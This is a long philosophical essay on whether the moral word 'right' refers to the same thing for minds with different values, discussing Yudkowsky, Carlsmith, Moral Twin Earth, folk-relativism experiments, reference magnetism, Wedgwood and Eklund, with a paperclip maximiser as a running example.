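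Even perfect agreement today would be only indirect evidence about extrapolated values. People can agree because they all make the same mistake, as Yudkowsky thinks they once did about slavery. Disagreement can also mislead, since two societies might stop disagreeing if both had the same facts. And people may approve of a norm because it benefits them. A maximiser living in a village of equally powerful neighbours would get more wire by returning favours and respecting property. Its neighbours might think it shared their morality for as long as it needed them.

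### Extrapolation might have no single result

So far the discussion has assumed that extrapolating Ann's values would produce one function. Yudkowsky relied on extrapolation only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, objected that the extrapolation might not be coherent at all. If a typical person's values had no coherent extrapolation, Yudkowsky's "right" would refer to nothing. Dai thought the word should still mean something in that case.

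Ann might first hear the best argument for counting every death equally, find it convincing and judge all later arguments in light of it. If she had first heard the best argument against killing, perhaps in a different mood, she might have ended up with Ben's values. If neither order is correct, there may be no fact about which values are hers on reflection.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky had proposed that a friendly AI should act on extrapolated human wishes where they cohere and hold back where they don't. This is sensible advice about what to build, but it doesn't define "right" for cases where they don't cohere. A better reply is to treat the word as partly indefinite. A man of two metres is definitely tall, but for many somewhat shorter men there is no definite answer. Similarly, an act could be definitely right if every acceptable way of extrapolating Ann's values favoured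 it. All of them might favour the hospital over the paperclips even if they disagreed about the last plan in the table. Dai's objection would then leave the word meaningless only if Ann's possible extrapolations agreed on nothing, which is hard to believe. The drawback is that some moral questions would have no answer, and these might include the ones people argue about most.

Dai (2011), in *Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics*, offered an argument that he thought better because it didn't depend on the details of extrapolation or coherence. It is in effect about whether a person shares a notion of "right" even with her own idealised self. Dai considers three possibilities. He finds it implausible that Yudkowsky's idealised self would never use the word. If it used the word in a different sense from Yudkowsky's, Yudkowsky should conclude that his theory has the meaning wrong. If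 it used the word in the same sense, its reasoning would be circular, since it would find that Yudkowsky should save someone if and only if it thought he should.

One commenter replied that there is no circle if the idealised self is a procedure that takes a statement and returns a score. If the score depends on whether some further thing is right, the procedure runs itself on that smaller question, which is harmless as long as the chain of questions ends. Dai called this perhaps the most promising solution, but still wanted to know what the idealised self would mean by "right" while it weighed, say, whether to maximise people's average or total welfare. The commenter had earlier admitted that different ways of extrapolating a person would probably not converge on every moral question, or agree to high precision on questions of quantity.

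### Would other people look like maximisers?

Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful AI whose goals left out even one important human value could produce a worthless future. An AI without boredom, for example, might replay a single excellent experience for ever. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks why this argument shouldn't apply to human beings too.

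Two value functions may rank ordinary options similarly. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of options, where the two rankings may differ, so the best option by one function could be poor or terrible by the other. Ann and Ben agreed about nine plans in ten. But if Ann could search every possible plan for the highest score, she might choose one that saved three billion people by killing one billion. That plan would score two billion for her and minus two billion for Ben.

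Carlsmith finds cases like this among people he knows. Some of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one spent inside machines that simulate perfect lives. Yudkowsky seems to think that such futures would have lost nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and the two groups even read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith points out that someone could go on to distrust even her own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly. He neither accepts this conclusion nor attributes it to Yudkowsky.

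The natural reply is that people would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". It may still be true, but Yudkowsky's own views make it harder for him to rely on it. To explain why an AI's goals might drift from ours, he has said that reality corrects a mind's false predictions but doesn't correct its values in a comparable way, so they could settle into many different coherent patterns. Human beings start much closer to each other than to AIs, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to converge.

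Yudkowsky could instead weaken the claim that value is fragile. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, and he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. The example of Ann and Ben is also set up to favour divergence, because their scores keep rising or falling at the same rate however many lives are involved. If Ann had other values as well, such as a strong objection to ruling over people who hadn't agreed to it, her best plan might look quite acceptable to Ben.

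Carlsmith asks how much one person would like a world shaped by another person's values. Ben could hate Ann's world while meaning exactly what she means by "right". One of them would then be mistaken, and great power would only make the mistake more harmful. Carlsmith's argument threatens a shared notion of "right" only when combined with Yudkowsky's view that each person's own extrapolated values determine what "right" refers to when that person uses it. The two kinds of utilitarian would presumably both use the 100 tonnes of iron for the hospital. On Yudkowsky's view, they could share a frame of reference for that choice but not for the choice of what to do with a galaxy.

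## Does "right" refer to the same thing for communities with different values?

Yudkowsky holds that what "right" refers to depends on the speaker's own values, but many words get their referents from how a whole community uses them. Ann's word "water" refers to the stuff in the rivers because she and everyone around her have used the word for that stuff. If "right" worked the same way, Ann and Ben could share a referent even if no amount of reflection would give them the same values. The philosopher Richard Boyd defended a theory of this kind, and Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons tried to refute it with a thought experiment about a second Earth.

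### Water and XYZ

The story adapts an older one by Hilary Putnam (1973), which he developed in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, except that its rivers and lakes contain XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a very long chemical formula, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

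In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, and an Earthling and her twin might have described what they drank in identical words. Putnam held that they were still talking about different liquids. So what "water" refers to depends partly on a speaker's surroundings, and not only on what she has in mind. It also follows that if an Earthling says water is H2O and a Twin Earther says it is not, both are telling the truth and they do not disagree.

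### Boyd's proposal

In *How to be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd extended this approach to moral words. He held that, roughly, a term refers to a property when causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say using the term approximately true of that property. For "water", these mechanisms include rough tests for recognising water, teaching people mostly true beliefs about it, and deferring to chemists. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) summarises the moral version as the claim that "good" refers to the one natural property that causally regulates how human beings use the word.

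Suppose the property is a tendency to meet human needs. If a custom leaves people hungry and frightened, they complain, others notice, and after some generations the society stops calling the custom "good". The property has then influenced how people use the word, although nobody had a definition of it.

Boyd's theory explains how people with opposed moral views can be talking about the same thing, much as physicists with opposed theories of the electron were all talking about electrons. It also gives realists an answer to Moore. "Is water H2O?" was an open question for competent speakers until chemists settled it, yet water is H2O. "Is meeting human needs good?" could be open in the same way. Ann and Ben presumably learned "right" in the same community. If one property regulates the word's use there, they really disagree about the plan that saves 60 people and kills 20.

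### A planet with different morals

R. M. Hare noticed a problem for theories like this long before Boyd. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary who lands among cannibals and finds that their most general word of praise sounds like the English "good". The cannibals apply it to bold people who collect many scalps, while the missionary applies it to the meek. If "good" mainly described the qualities of the people each group praises, the missionary and the cannibals would be describing different qualities and could not contradict each other. But Hare thought they could disagree about who is good. As David Merli explains in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Hare concluded that the primary meaning of such words is evaluative: to call someone good is to endorse that person.

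Horgan and Timmons published their own argument, aimed directly at Boyd, in 1991. Freiman sets out the details in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014).

1. On Earth, a single natural property causally regulates the use of "right". Suppose that some consequentialist theory describes this property, so that whether an act has it depends on the act's consequences.
2. Moral Twin Earth is almost the same as Earth. Its people also judge acts and institutions with a word "right", and they usually act on these judgements. But a different property regulates their word, and a deontological theory describes it, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best consequences. The difference is due to temperament, since Twin Earthers feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less strongly.
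3. If Boyd's theory is true, "right" has two meanings on the two planets, just as "water" does in Putnam's story.
4. Intuitively, though, Earthlings and Twin Earthers who argue about what is right really do disagree.
5. So Boyd's theory is false of moral words.

Suppose the owner of our 100 tonnes of iron has promised it to a shipbuilder, and then learns that using it for a hospital would save more lives. The Earthlings say it is right to break the promise, and the Twin Earthers say it isn't. On Boyd's theory, both are correct. In the case of water, an Earthling would withdraw her objection as soon as she heard about XYZ. But if she learned that a different property regulates the Twin Earthers' word "right", she would probably still insist that the iron should go to the hospital. Timmons adds that if Boyd were correct, both sides ought to find further debate foolish, and it is hard to believe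 that they would.

The same method can produce counterexamples to many other theories. Whatever natural relation a theory uses to connect "right" with its referent, one can imagine a planet where that relation picks out something else. In their 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons suppose that all humans would accept one moral theory after ideal reflection and that Martians would accept another. They call a theory "chauvinistic" if it gives "right" two meanings in this case, because it builds one species' standards into the word's meaning. They were writing about Boyd and his fellow realist David Brink, but the charge also applies to Yudkowsky.

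The Moral Twin Earth argument attacks a theory of how "right" gets its referent, and doesn't itself show that the word has the same referent on both planets. Hare would say that speakers on both planets use the word to perform the same act, commending. A realist might appeal to "reference magnetism", the idea that one property is such a natural candidate that every word used in this way will refer to it. Still, according to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the objection is fatal to every version of naturalist moral realism it applies to.

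### Is there enough detail in the story?

Merli thinks the Twin Earth example becomes less convincing once its details are filled in. On Boyd's theory, what "right" refers to depends on a community's whole moral practice, including which cases it treats as clear and how it settles disputes. If the Twin Earthers' practice were identical to ours, they would eventually reach the same conclusions as us, so their practice must differ from ours at the start. If the difference is small, it need not change what "right" refers to. People on Earth already hold very different moral views, and a theory that can give all of them one referent can presumably include the Twin Earthers. If the difference is large, our intuitions about what the Twin Earthers mean become weaker and less significant.

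Horgan and Timmons do specify that people on Twin Earth feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do. But Earth already has both guilt-ridden and soft-hearted people, and it isn't obvious why a change in the proportions should give a whole planet a different moral theory. To this extent, Merli is right that the story needs more detail. His reply, however, depends on the hope that moral reflection could settle on only a few theories. He suggests that theories which mix consequentialist and deontological elements may be unstable, so that many different starting points would lead to the same theory. If he is wrong about that, a small difference in temperament could lead two communities to different moral theories.

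Merli also considers the story exactly as told. The Earthlings who finally settle on consequentialism will have examined the Twin Earthers' theory and rejected it. They will be better informed than we are, and Merli thinks they would deny that the Twin Earthers mean the same thing by "right" as they do. He concludes that we should trust them over our own intuition that the meaning is shared. He thinks we have that intuition because each theory captures part of our present, unrefined moral thinking.

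This is less convincing. Consequentialists today have also considered deontology and rejected it, and they generally say that deontologists are wrong about what is right, not that they are discussing something else. It is unclear why more reflection would change this. Merli concedes that if the two final theories were very similar, even his improved thinkers would say that the words meant the same thing, though he doubts that two similar theories could both be fully coherent and stable.

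Levy (2011), in *Moore on Twin Earth*, agrees that the case needs more detail and thinks there are two ways to supply it. On one, the Twin Earthers turn out to agree with us, and on the other they do not make moral judgements at all. Which is correct depends on what explains the difference between the planets. For example, if breaking a promise left a Twin Earther sick with guilt for years, a consequentialist on Earth might accept that Twin Earthers should keep nearly all their promises. The two planets would then be applying the same standard in different circumstances.

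### Intuitions about somebody else's language

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that readers have the intuition in step 4 but denies that it is evidence. Putnam's readers apply a word of their own language when they decide whether XYZ is water, whereas Horgan and Timmons's readers decide whether a word in a language they don't speak means the same as one of theirs. Calling the foreign word "right" makes this difference easy to miss, so Dowell suggests calling it "R". Being a competent speaker of English doesn't include the ability to make such comparisons. Someone can talk competently about elms without knowing how closely the use of a word in an imaginary language must resemble that of "elm" for the two to have the same meaning.

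Dowell supports this with facts about how children learn to talk. By the end of high school, the average child has learned about 60,000 words, many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, and may have come across it only in bathtubs and cups. She can still ask for it and tell other people where it is, without any general rule for picking out water in every possible environment. Children learn moral words early too, and it would be odd if this required the skills of a field linguist.

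Horgan and Timmons compare intuitions about meaning to intuitions about grammar, which linguists accept as fallible evidence. The comparison rather helps Dowell, since linguists ask speakers about the grammar of their own language. But Horgan and Timmons also ask us to picture humans and Martians who meet, learn each other's languages and live together. Before long, some people would have grown up speaking both languages. If they translated the Martian word as "right", they would be drawing on their knowledge of both.

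Dowell could answer that even they might be mistaken. Dowell borrows a theory from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which a word's reference depends on what has kept people using it, and speakers may know nothing about that. This position is coherent, but it makes translation surprisingly uncertain. A more recent paper, *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, sets foreign languages aside and argues that causal theories also do badly at determining whether two thoughts in the same person's mind have the same content.

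If Dowell is right, an objection to Boyd's theory fails, but the theory gains no positive support. Hare and others who count the intuition in favour of their own theories would lose that support.

### Accepting that they do not disagree

Some realists accept step 3. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, describes critics of Horgan and Timmons who recommend this. These critics say that readers have the contrary intuition because they have missed hidden details of the case or are misled by the limits of their own knowledge. Rubin argues that the original argument survives. Horgan and Timmons have published a reply to Jorn Sonderholm, who tried in 2013 to show that the intuition is unreliable.

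Horgan and Timmons think the same problem arises at home, where it may be harder to accept that there is no disagreement than it is with a distant planet. They quote Putnam's account of a Harvard colleague, Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare is morally impermissible. Nozick thought private charity should deal with any illiteracy that closing public schools might cause. Putnam thought Nozick's absolute right to property was counterintuitive and poorly supported, while Nozick thought Putnam was being paternalistic. Both had thought hard about the matter. On Boyd's theory, if different properties regulate their uses of "wrong", they were not contradicting each other.

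Boyd has a better answer than Horgan and Timmons allow, because the mechanisms he describes are largely social. Putnam and Nozick learned the word "right" from the same community, corrected their use of it in response to others, and argued about it with the same people. One property might therefore regulate the word for both of them, however much their theories differed. Yudkowsky can't give this answer and would have to hope that one of the two would change his mind on further reflection.

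Accepting step 3 for Moral Twin Earth itself also has a drawback. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, describes a visitor to that planet who knows both what is right in our sense and what is right in theirs. She still has to choose which kind of knowledge to consult. She may know that sending the promised iron to the hospital is right in our sense and that sending it to the shipbuilder is right in theirs, and still not have decided where to send it.

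### Good of its kind

Freiman tries to keep both the disagreement and the realism by reinterpreting "good". He starts from Peter Geach's observation that a gold doubloon is both gold and a doubloon, but a big ant is only big for an ant. Geach argued that "good" works like "big". A good knife cuts well, but calling something good without saying what kind of thing it is doesn't pick out any property. According to Freiman, "morally good" means good as a human being, and the standard comes from how human beings characteristically function, whatever that turns out to be.

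If Twin Earthers share our nature, "good human being" refers to the same property on both planets, and at least one side has false beliefs about it. Freiman compares this to a dispute about lions. Ethologists on one planet who said that good lions have dull claws and weak jaws would be mistaken if the lions there were like ours.

Freiman then considers Twin Earthers with a very different nature, who resemble worker ants with the power to reason and have no special concern for their kin and little for their own lives. He readily accepts that "good human being" would refer to a different property on their planet, and says this is no more troubling than the fact that good lions differ from good elephants. He also argues that this case doesn't help Horgan and Timmons, because their argument requires the relevant natural facts to be roughly the same on both planets.

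This reply answers the original story if human nature is definite enough to decide between rival moral theories. Freiman gives reasons to think that human nature rules out utilitarianism, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it rules out every alternative, and he aims only to defend this kind of naturalism against one objection. The reply also faces the difficulty that people argue about what to do, not only about who is a good specimen. A Twin Earther might agree that keeping a promise at the cost of lives is uncharacteristic of human beings and still maintain that the owner of the iron must keep his promise.

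### How people judge aliens who want pentagons

Everyone in this debate appeals to what seems natural to say, which experiments can test. In a 2004 experiment by Shaun Nichols, two characters disagreed about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. About 78% of participants said that one character was right and the other wrong, and most other early research also suggested that people believe in objective moral truths. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) suspected that participants gave these answers because they had been imagining people like themselves.

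In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. For each act, students were told that one of their classmates thinks it is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. The second judge differed between three groups of students. In the first group it was Sam, an ordinary student at the same college. In the second it was a Mamilon, a member of an imaginary Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture. In the third it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

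A later study tested whether the differences would disappear once people could compare the cases. It gave all three to each of 61 students at the College of Charleston, and the differences remained.

| Who thinks the act is permissible | New York, mean rating | Charleston, mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, a fellow student | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The other four studies tested different explanations. To see whether the pattern was peculiar to Americans, Sarkissian and colleagues repeated the first study with 151 students at the National University of Singapore. The pattern was the same but the effect was smaller, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings against 16% in New York. Another study, with 118 Charleston students, varied whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian. This had no overall effect, whereas the identity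 of the judge still mattered a great deal. (Ratings were especially high when everyone in the story was local.)

To check whether the participants were relativists about everything, the researchers asked 88 Duke University students about a classmate who disagrees with a Mamilon. The mean rating was 3.3 when the dispute was about robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or breaking a promise to take a sick child to surgery. It was 5.5 when the dispute was about whether pasta grows on trees or Napoleon rode into battle in a helicopter. The last study, with 90 Duke students, asked separately whether one belief must be incorrect and whether one person must lack a good reason for their belief. Agreement that one belief must be incorrect averaged 2.93 for the moral cases and 4.67 for the others, while agreement that one person must lack a good reason averaged 4.4 and 3.0. So the participants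 were not merely excusing the Mamilon for lacking information.

Sarkissian and colleagues compare moral judgements to claims about the seasons. Two people in New York who disagree about whether January is a winter month can't both be correct, but a New Yorker and an Australian can give different answers and both be correct. They conclude that the more people think about radically different ways of life, the more they lean towards relativism.

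The results make step 4 look less secure than Horgan and Timmons suppose, since opinion about the Mamilon was close to the midpoint of the scale. But the Twin Earthers are much more like us than the Mamilons are. Individual answers also varied widely. In New York the standard deviation for the Pentar was 2.28, so a fair number of participants must have thought that even in that case somebody was wrong. All the participants were students. And the researchers didn't ask whether the Pentar's word had the same meaning as the classmate's. A participant who gave a low rating might have thought the word had two meanings, or that it had one meaning with a hidden reference to a standard, as "winter" has to a hemisphere, or that a Pentar has no moral opinions at all.

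Moss and colleagues (2025) describe lay thinking about morality as pluralistic, because people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and disagree about which are which. Citing the 2011 study, they list social distance as one of several influences. *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) reports that people take consensus as evidence that a claim is universally true. It also found that people who reject universal moral truth usually still regard highly atypical positions as mistaken. Approval of killing an ugly child is highly atypical, so the mild ratings for the Pentar make sense only if people judge the Pentar by what is normal for Pentars, or don't think of it as taking a moral position.

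### From Twin Earth to the maximiser

A Pentar differs from a paperclip maximiser only in the shape of what it makes. In both studies, participants were least inclined to say that someone must be wrong when one of the judges was a Pentar. If Dowell is right, we can learn little about meaning from judgements like these. But the intuition of disagreement on Moral Twin Earth may also fail to carry over to the maximiser for reasons that don't depend on the ratings.

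Horgan and Timmons stipulate that different properties regulate the two words, so the intuition can't rest on a common property. It seems to rest on how the Twin Earthers use their word. They praise and blame people with it, feel guilty when they act against it, and use it to argue about how to live, so it seems natural to translate it as "right". The maximiser need not do any of this. If it wastes a tonne of wire, it will change its plans, but it need not feel guilty. It might scold a supplier or flatter him, depending on which brought in more wire. Its word "right" need only pick out the plans that lead to the most paperclips, and a translator who watched it would have little reason to choose a moral word. Levy's suggestion that the Twin Earthers might not be moralisers at all is debatable, but it fits the maximiser well.

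Suppose we add the missing behaviour by imagining a society of maximisers who put each other on trial for melting down clips and are ashamed of their own lapses. Their word for "right" would then have much the same role as ours, and some readers will feel that we do disagree with them. Others will think of the Pebblesorters, who fight wars over their heaps without disputing anything a gardener believes. Merli suspects that Hare's mistake was to try to identify moral language by its form alone, ignoring its content, which is certainly different here. On Merli's account, the quarrel with Moral Twin Earth feels real because consequentialism and deontology both capture something we already care about. Counting paperclips doesn't, so on this account we should expect the feeling to be weak or absent.

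On Boyd's theory, the answer depends on where the maximiser got its word for "right". If it arose far from Earth and its word has only ever tracked the number of paperclips, the word refers to that number. If it learned English from human beings and defers to them about difficult cases, the same property may regulate its use of "right" as regulates ours. Its word would then have the same referent as ours, and it would truly say that it is right to build the hospital while it made 100 million paperclips. It would disagree with the humane agent only if it misjudged some moral question, as any English speaker might. On Freiman's account, they also have no dispute, since the maximiser can agree that a good human being would build the hospital and point out that it isn't a human being.

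Merli proposes that moral words refer to natural properties, as Boyd thought, but that a separate "ought", the last one before action, expresses a decision rather than describing anything. Earthlings and Twin Earthers could then clash over what to do even if "right" meant different things on each planet. The maximiser also has to decide what to do with the iron, so it could clash with the humane agent in the same way, even without anything like guilt, blame or a moral vocabulary. Philosophers dispute whether such a clash is a disagreement when the two agents share no meanings.

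## Could "right" have one reference for every mind that uses it?

On Boyd's theory, two communities mean different things by "right" if different properties regulate their use of the word. On Yudkowsky's, two minds mean different things by it if their extrapolated values differ. On two other theories, the word would have the same referent despite such differences. On the first, very different speakers all refer to one property because it is a much better candidate than its rivals. On the second, any word that plays a certain part in deciding what to do refers to the same property, whatever its users apply it to. If either theory is correct and covers the maximiser, the maximiser may simply be wrong about the iron.

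### Reference magnetism

David Lewis proposed the first theory in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He was answering an argument that what speakers say and believe can't settle what their words refer to, because too many interpretations would make all of it true. For example, a thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has called green so far is also grue, so past use of "green" fits both properties equally well, yet nobody thinks the word might refer to being grue.

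Lewis's explanation was that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, whereas the grue things are a mixed lot. Roughly, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the world's most basic properties. A word refers to the candidate with the best combination of naturalness and fit with use. Philosophers call this reference magnetism. ("Natural" here means something like "marking a real division in the world". A property could be natural in this sense even if no science studied it.)

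Suppose the Earthlings and the Twin Earthers have each judged the same 100 acts. Each community mostly follows its own moral theory but makes exceptions that fit no simple rule. One complicated property matches the Earthlings' verdicts almost exactly, another matches the Twin Earthers', and a third property is simpler than both. In the table, "fit" is the number of a community's verdicts that would be true if its word "right" referred to that property. The naturalness scores, and the rule of adding them to the fit, are only for illustration.

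| Candidate | Fit, Earth | Fit, Twin Earth | Naturalness | Total, Earth | Total, Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's complicated property | 95 | 65 | 4 | 99 | 69 |
| Twin Earth's complicated property | 65 | 95 | 4 | 69 | 99 |
| The simpler property | 80 | 70 | 40 | 120 | 110 |

The simpler property has the highest total for both communities, so both words refer to it. This means the Earthlings have misjudged 20 acts and the Twin Earthers 30. When the two communities disagree about an act, one of them is mistaken, even if nobody on either planet can define the property they are arguing about.

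The result depends on how much naturalness counts, which Lewis left open. If it counted half as much, the simpler property would still score higher on Earth, 100 to 97, but it would score lower on Twin Earth, 90 to 97, so the two words would refer to different things.

Mark van Roojen used magnetism against Horgan and Timmons in *Knowing Enough to Disagree* (2006), and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson developed the reply in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016). The reply requires a moral property that is more natural, or "elite", as Lewis put it, than its close rivals. Rightness must do more than exist, because the complicated properties in the table exist too. Rightness doesn't appear in fundamental physics, but van Roojen answers that a property can be natural relative to a subject. Being a predator, for example, marks a real division in ecology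 but not in physics.

If Yudkowsky is right about how complicated human values are, rightness looks like a worse candidate for a reference magnet than paperclip yield, since "paperclip" can be defined in a paragraph. Arbital warns that it could be dangerous for AI developers to believe that rightness has low algorithmic complexity, meaning that a short program could compute it. A realist can reply that complicated verdicts may have a simple source. The Pebblesorters' list of correct heap sizes looks irregular, but the sizes are all prime, and "prime" has a very short definition. Ethics might have a short definition too, though nobody has yet found one.

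Even if there is a suitable property, it is hard for magnetism to make the maximiser's label refer to it. Suppose that the maximiser applies its label to whichever acts yield more paperclips, and that these include half of the 100 acts, chosen more or less at random as far as morality goes. Paperclip yield fits all of the maximiser's verdicts, so with a naturalness score of 4 it totals 104. The simpler property fits about 50 of the verdicts and totals 90. It would need a naturalness score above 54 to beat paperclip yield. But then "profitable" would also refer to the simpler property, if profit were equally unrelated to morality, and accountants who used the word would be talking about ethics. Van Roojen could avoid this by saying that magnetism works only on moral words. He would then need some reason to count the maximiser's label as a moral word, other than what the maximiser applies it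 to.

### Why anyone should follow the joints

Followers of Lewis say that natural properties "carve nature at the joints". According to *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023), Lewis and Theodore Sider also hold that theories ought to use such properties and are better for doing so. In *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018), Shamik Dasgupta asked why. A physicist could describe the world in terms of grue without saying anything false. Realists insist that she would still be missing something, but Dasgupta argues that they have no acceptable explanation of why natural properties deserve special treatment. Calling the properties "natural" or "elite" makes them sound important but gives no reason to care about them.

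The same question arises for moral joints. We could tell the maximiser that one property of acts is a joint in nature, that building hospitals has this property, and that paperclip yield is not a joint. The maximiser could believe all of this and still ask what joints have to do with how to use iron.

It also arises for the moral tags that Arbital rejects, which it calls "XML tags" after a format for labelling parts of a document. The tags would give nobody a reason to care about them, though Arbital describes some attractions of the idea. An unequal division of a pie could be unfair even if none of the people eating it noticed, because it would still carry the tag. People would learn about morality by reading the tags more carefully.

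Realists have a good answer to Arbital's objection that swapping the tags could not make a murder good. Most of them think that two events exactly alike in every other respect can't differ in whether they are right, so nobody could move the "tag" from one event to another and leave the events otherwise unchanged. Arbital makes the same point about its six apples, whose number nobody can change without changing the apples or the table. Realists have more trouble explaining how brains could detect rightness. Counting helped our ancestors because there really were three lions and not two, but it is much less clear that the rightness of an act, apart from its effects, ever helped anybody survive.

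The realist should probably reply to Dasgupta's question that magnetism explains how a word comes to refer to rightness, and that being a joint was never meant to be a reason for doing anything. The reason to build the hospital is that it would treat 20,000 patients a year, or that building it is right, and neither reason involves joints. *Realism and the Value of Explanation* defends the bolder reply that normative claims about natural properties need no further explanation. It adds that Dasgupta and other opponents of realism face a similar challenge. This seems fair, because anyone who thinks some ways of describing the world are better than others will eventually run out of reasons for thinking so.

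Yudkowsky also has to explain why anybody should care about the output of an enormous function. He would answer that the function is worked out from what the person asking already cares about. That would satisfy the humane agent, but the maximiser can say the same about its own function. So Yudkowsky connects "right" with what motivates each speaker only by letting the word refer to different things for different speakers.

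### An "ought" fixed by its role

Ralph Wedgwood tries to keep both the connection with action and the single referent. He set out his theory in *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001) and *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). The word "and" illustrates the idea. Accepting "it is cold and it is raining" commits you to accepting each of the two claims, and accepting both claims commits you to accepting the whole sentence. Only one meaning guarantees that these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. Any word that works by these rules therefore means "and", even if its users sometimes reason badly.

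For Wedgwood, the rule for "ought" leads from a judgement to an intention. If Ann judges that she ought, all things considered, to send the iron to the hospital, it would be irrational for her to keep that judgement without intending to send it. Wedgwood holds that intentions, though not true or false, can be correct or incorrect, and that "ought" refers to whatever property makes an act the correct one to intend. On this view, the fit columns in the table no longer matter. A cruel person and a kind one could apply "ought" to entirely different acts and still refer to the same property, because each uses the word to settle what to do.

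The label that guides the maximiser's choices could have this role. Suppose the maximiser first works out which plan yields the most paperclips, then separately asks which plan to carry out. It treats its answer as settling what to intend, and regards any failure to follow through as a fault of its own. On Wedgwood's theory, its label then means "ought". If the correct thing to intend is the hospital, the maximiser has been wrong about the iron, and presumably about nearly every other important decision it has made.

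Now suppose that the label only records how many paperclips a plan would yield, and that the machine is wired to carry out whichever plan has the highest number. The humane agent also believes that the wire-drawing plan would yield 100 million paperclips, but this belief doesn't commit it to intending anything. So the label isn't an "ought", and the maximiser has no belief, true or false, about what it ought to do with the iron.

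The usual description of the maximiser fits both cases. It specifies what the agent wants and how cleverly it pursues that goal, and in both cases the agent turns the iron into wire. Yudkowsky's machine for saving children clearly belongs to the second kind, since it simply carries out the plan it finds. A maximiser that can revise its plans and reflect on its own thinking is harder to classify. If a jammed relay stopped it from acting on its best plan, one could say that it had been irrational or just that it had broken down. Some philosophers would say that any real agent must treat some question as the question of what to do, but that is a claim about agency that Wedgwood's account of reference doesn't establish.

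The first case is also less uncharitable than it may seem, even though it makes a brilliant agent wrong about almost everything it decides. An astrologer who calculates flawlessly and lets the planets settle every choice may be wrong nearly every day about what she ought to do, but we still understand her as asking that question.

The word "correct" causes a more serious difficulty. A belief is correct if it is true, but what makes an intention correct is much less obvious. If it is correct to intend whatever best serves one's final goals, the maximiser is correct to intend to make paperclips. Wedgwood needs a standard that doesn't vary with the agent's goals. If there is one, his theory explains how every "ought" could refer to what meets it, but the theory assumes the standard rather than establishing it.

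### Ought and ought*

The philosopher Matti Eklund doubts that a word's normative role fixes its reference at all. "Normative role" is his term for whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from the use of ordinary descriptive words. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), he restates a problem from his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He finds it mysterious how facts about guiding or motivating action could determine which property a word refers to. Prominent theories of moral reference also rely on factors other than role, such as causes in Boyd's theory. If role alone doesn't fix reference, there could be an alternative normative concept, written ought*, with the same role as "ought" but a different referent.

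McPherson's review *Choosing Normative Concepts*, which shares its title with the book, illustrates the problem with a Bad Guy who does bad things. If you tell him that he ought not to have done what he did, he replies, correctly, that he did what he ought* to have done. He can answer every further criticism that uses one of your normative concepts with one of his own, and never say anything false. This is worrying only if his concepts have the same role as yours. If they were only the rules of a horrible game that he enjoys, you could criticise him for playing it.

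A society of maximisers might have a word, "ought*", that plays the role of our "ought" but refers to paperclip yield. It would then be true that we ought to build the hospital and that we ought* to make paperclips, and both societies would know this. The question that seems to remain is which concept to go by, but Eklund argues that we can't state it properly. "Which concept ought we to use?" is about what we ought to do, so we can expect the answer to favour "ought". We can likewise expect the answer to "Which concept ought* we to use?" to favour "ought*". If we ask which concept has some descriptive feature, such as being more natural, we have changed the subject, since someone deciding how to live isn't wondering about that. And if we say that the feature is the one we ought to care about, we are using "ought" to state the question again.

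Yudkowsky said something similar about the paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser, and concluded that there was nothing left to dispute. Eklund says he may hold this view too. He raises the problem for a position he calls ardent realism. Ardent realists require more than objective facts about what we ought to do. They think that "reality itself favors certain ways of valuing and acting". A more modest realist can accept that there are facts about ought and equally objective facts about ought*, without requiring anything further.

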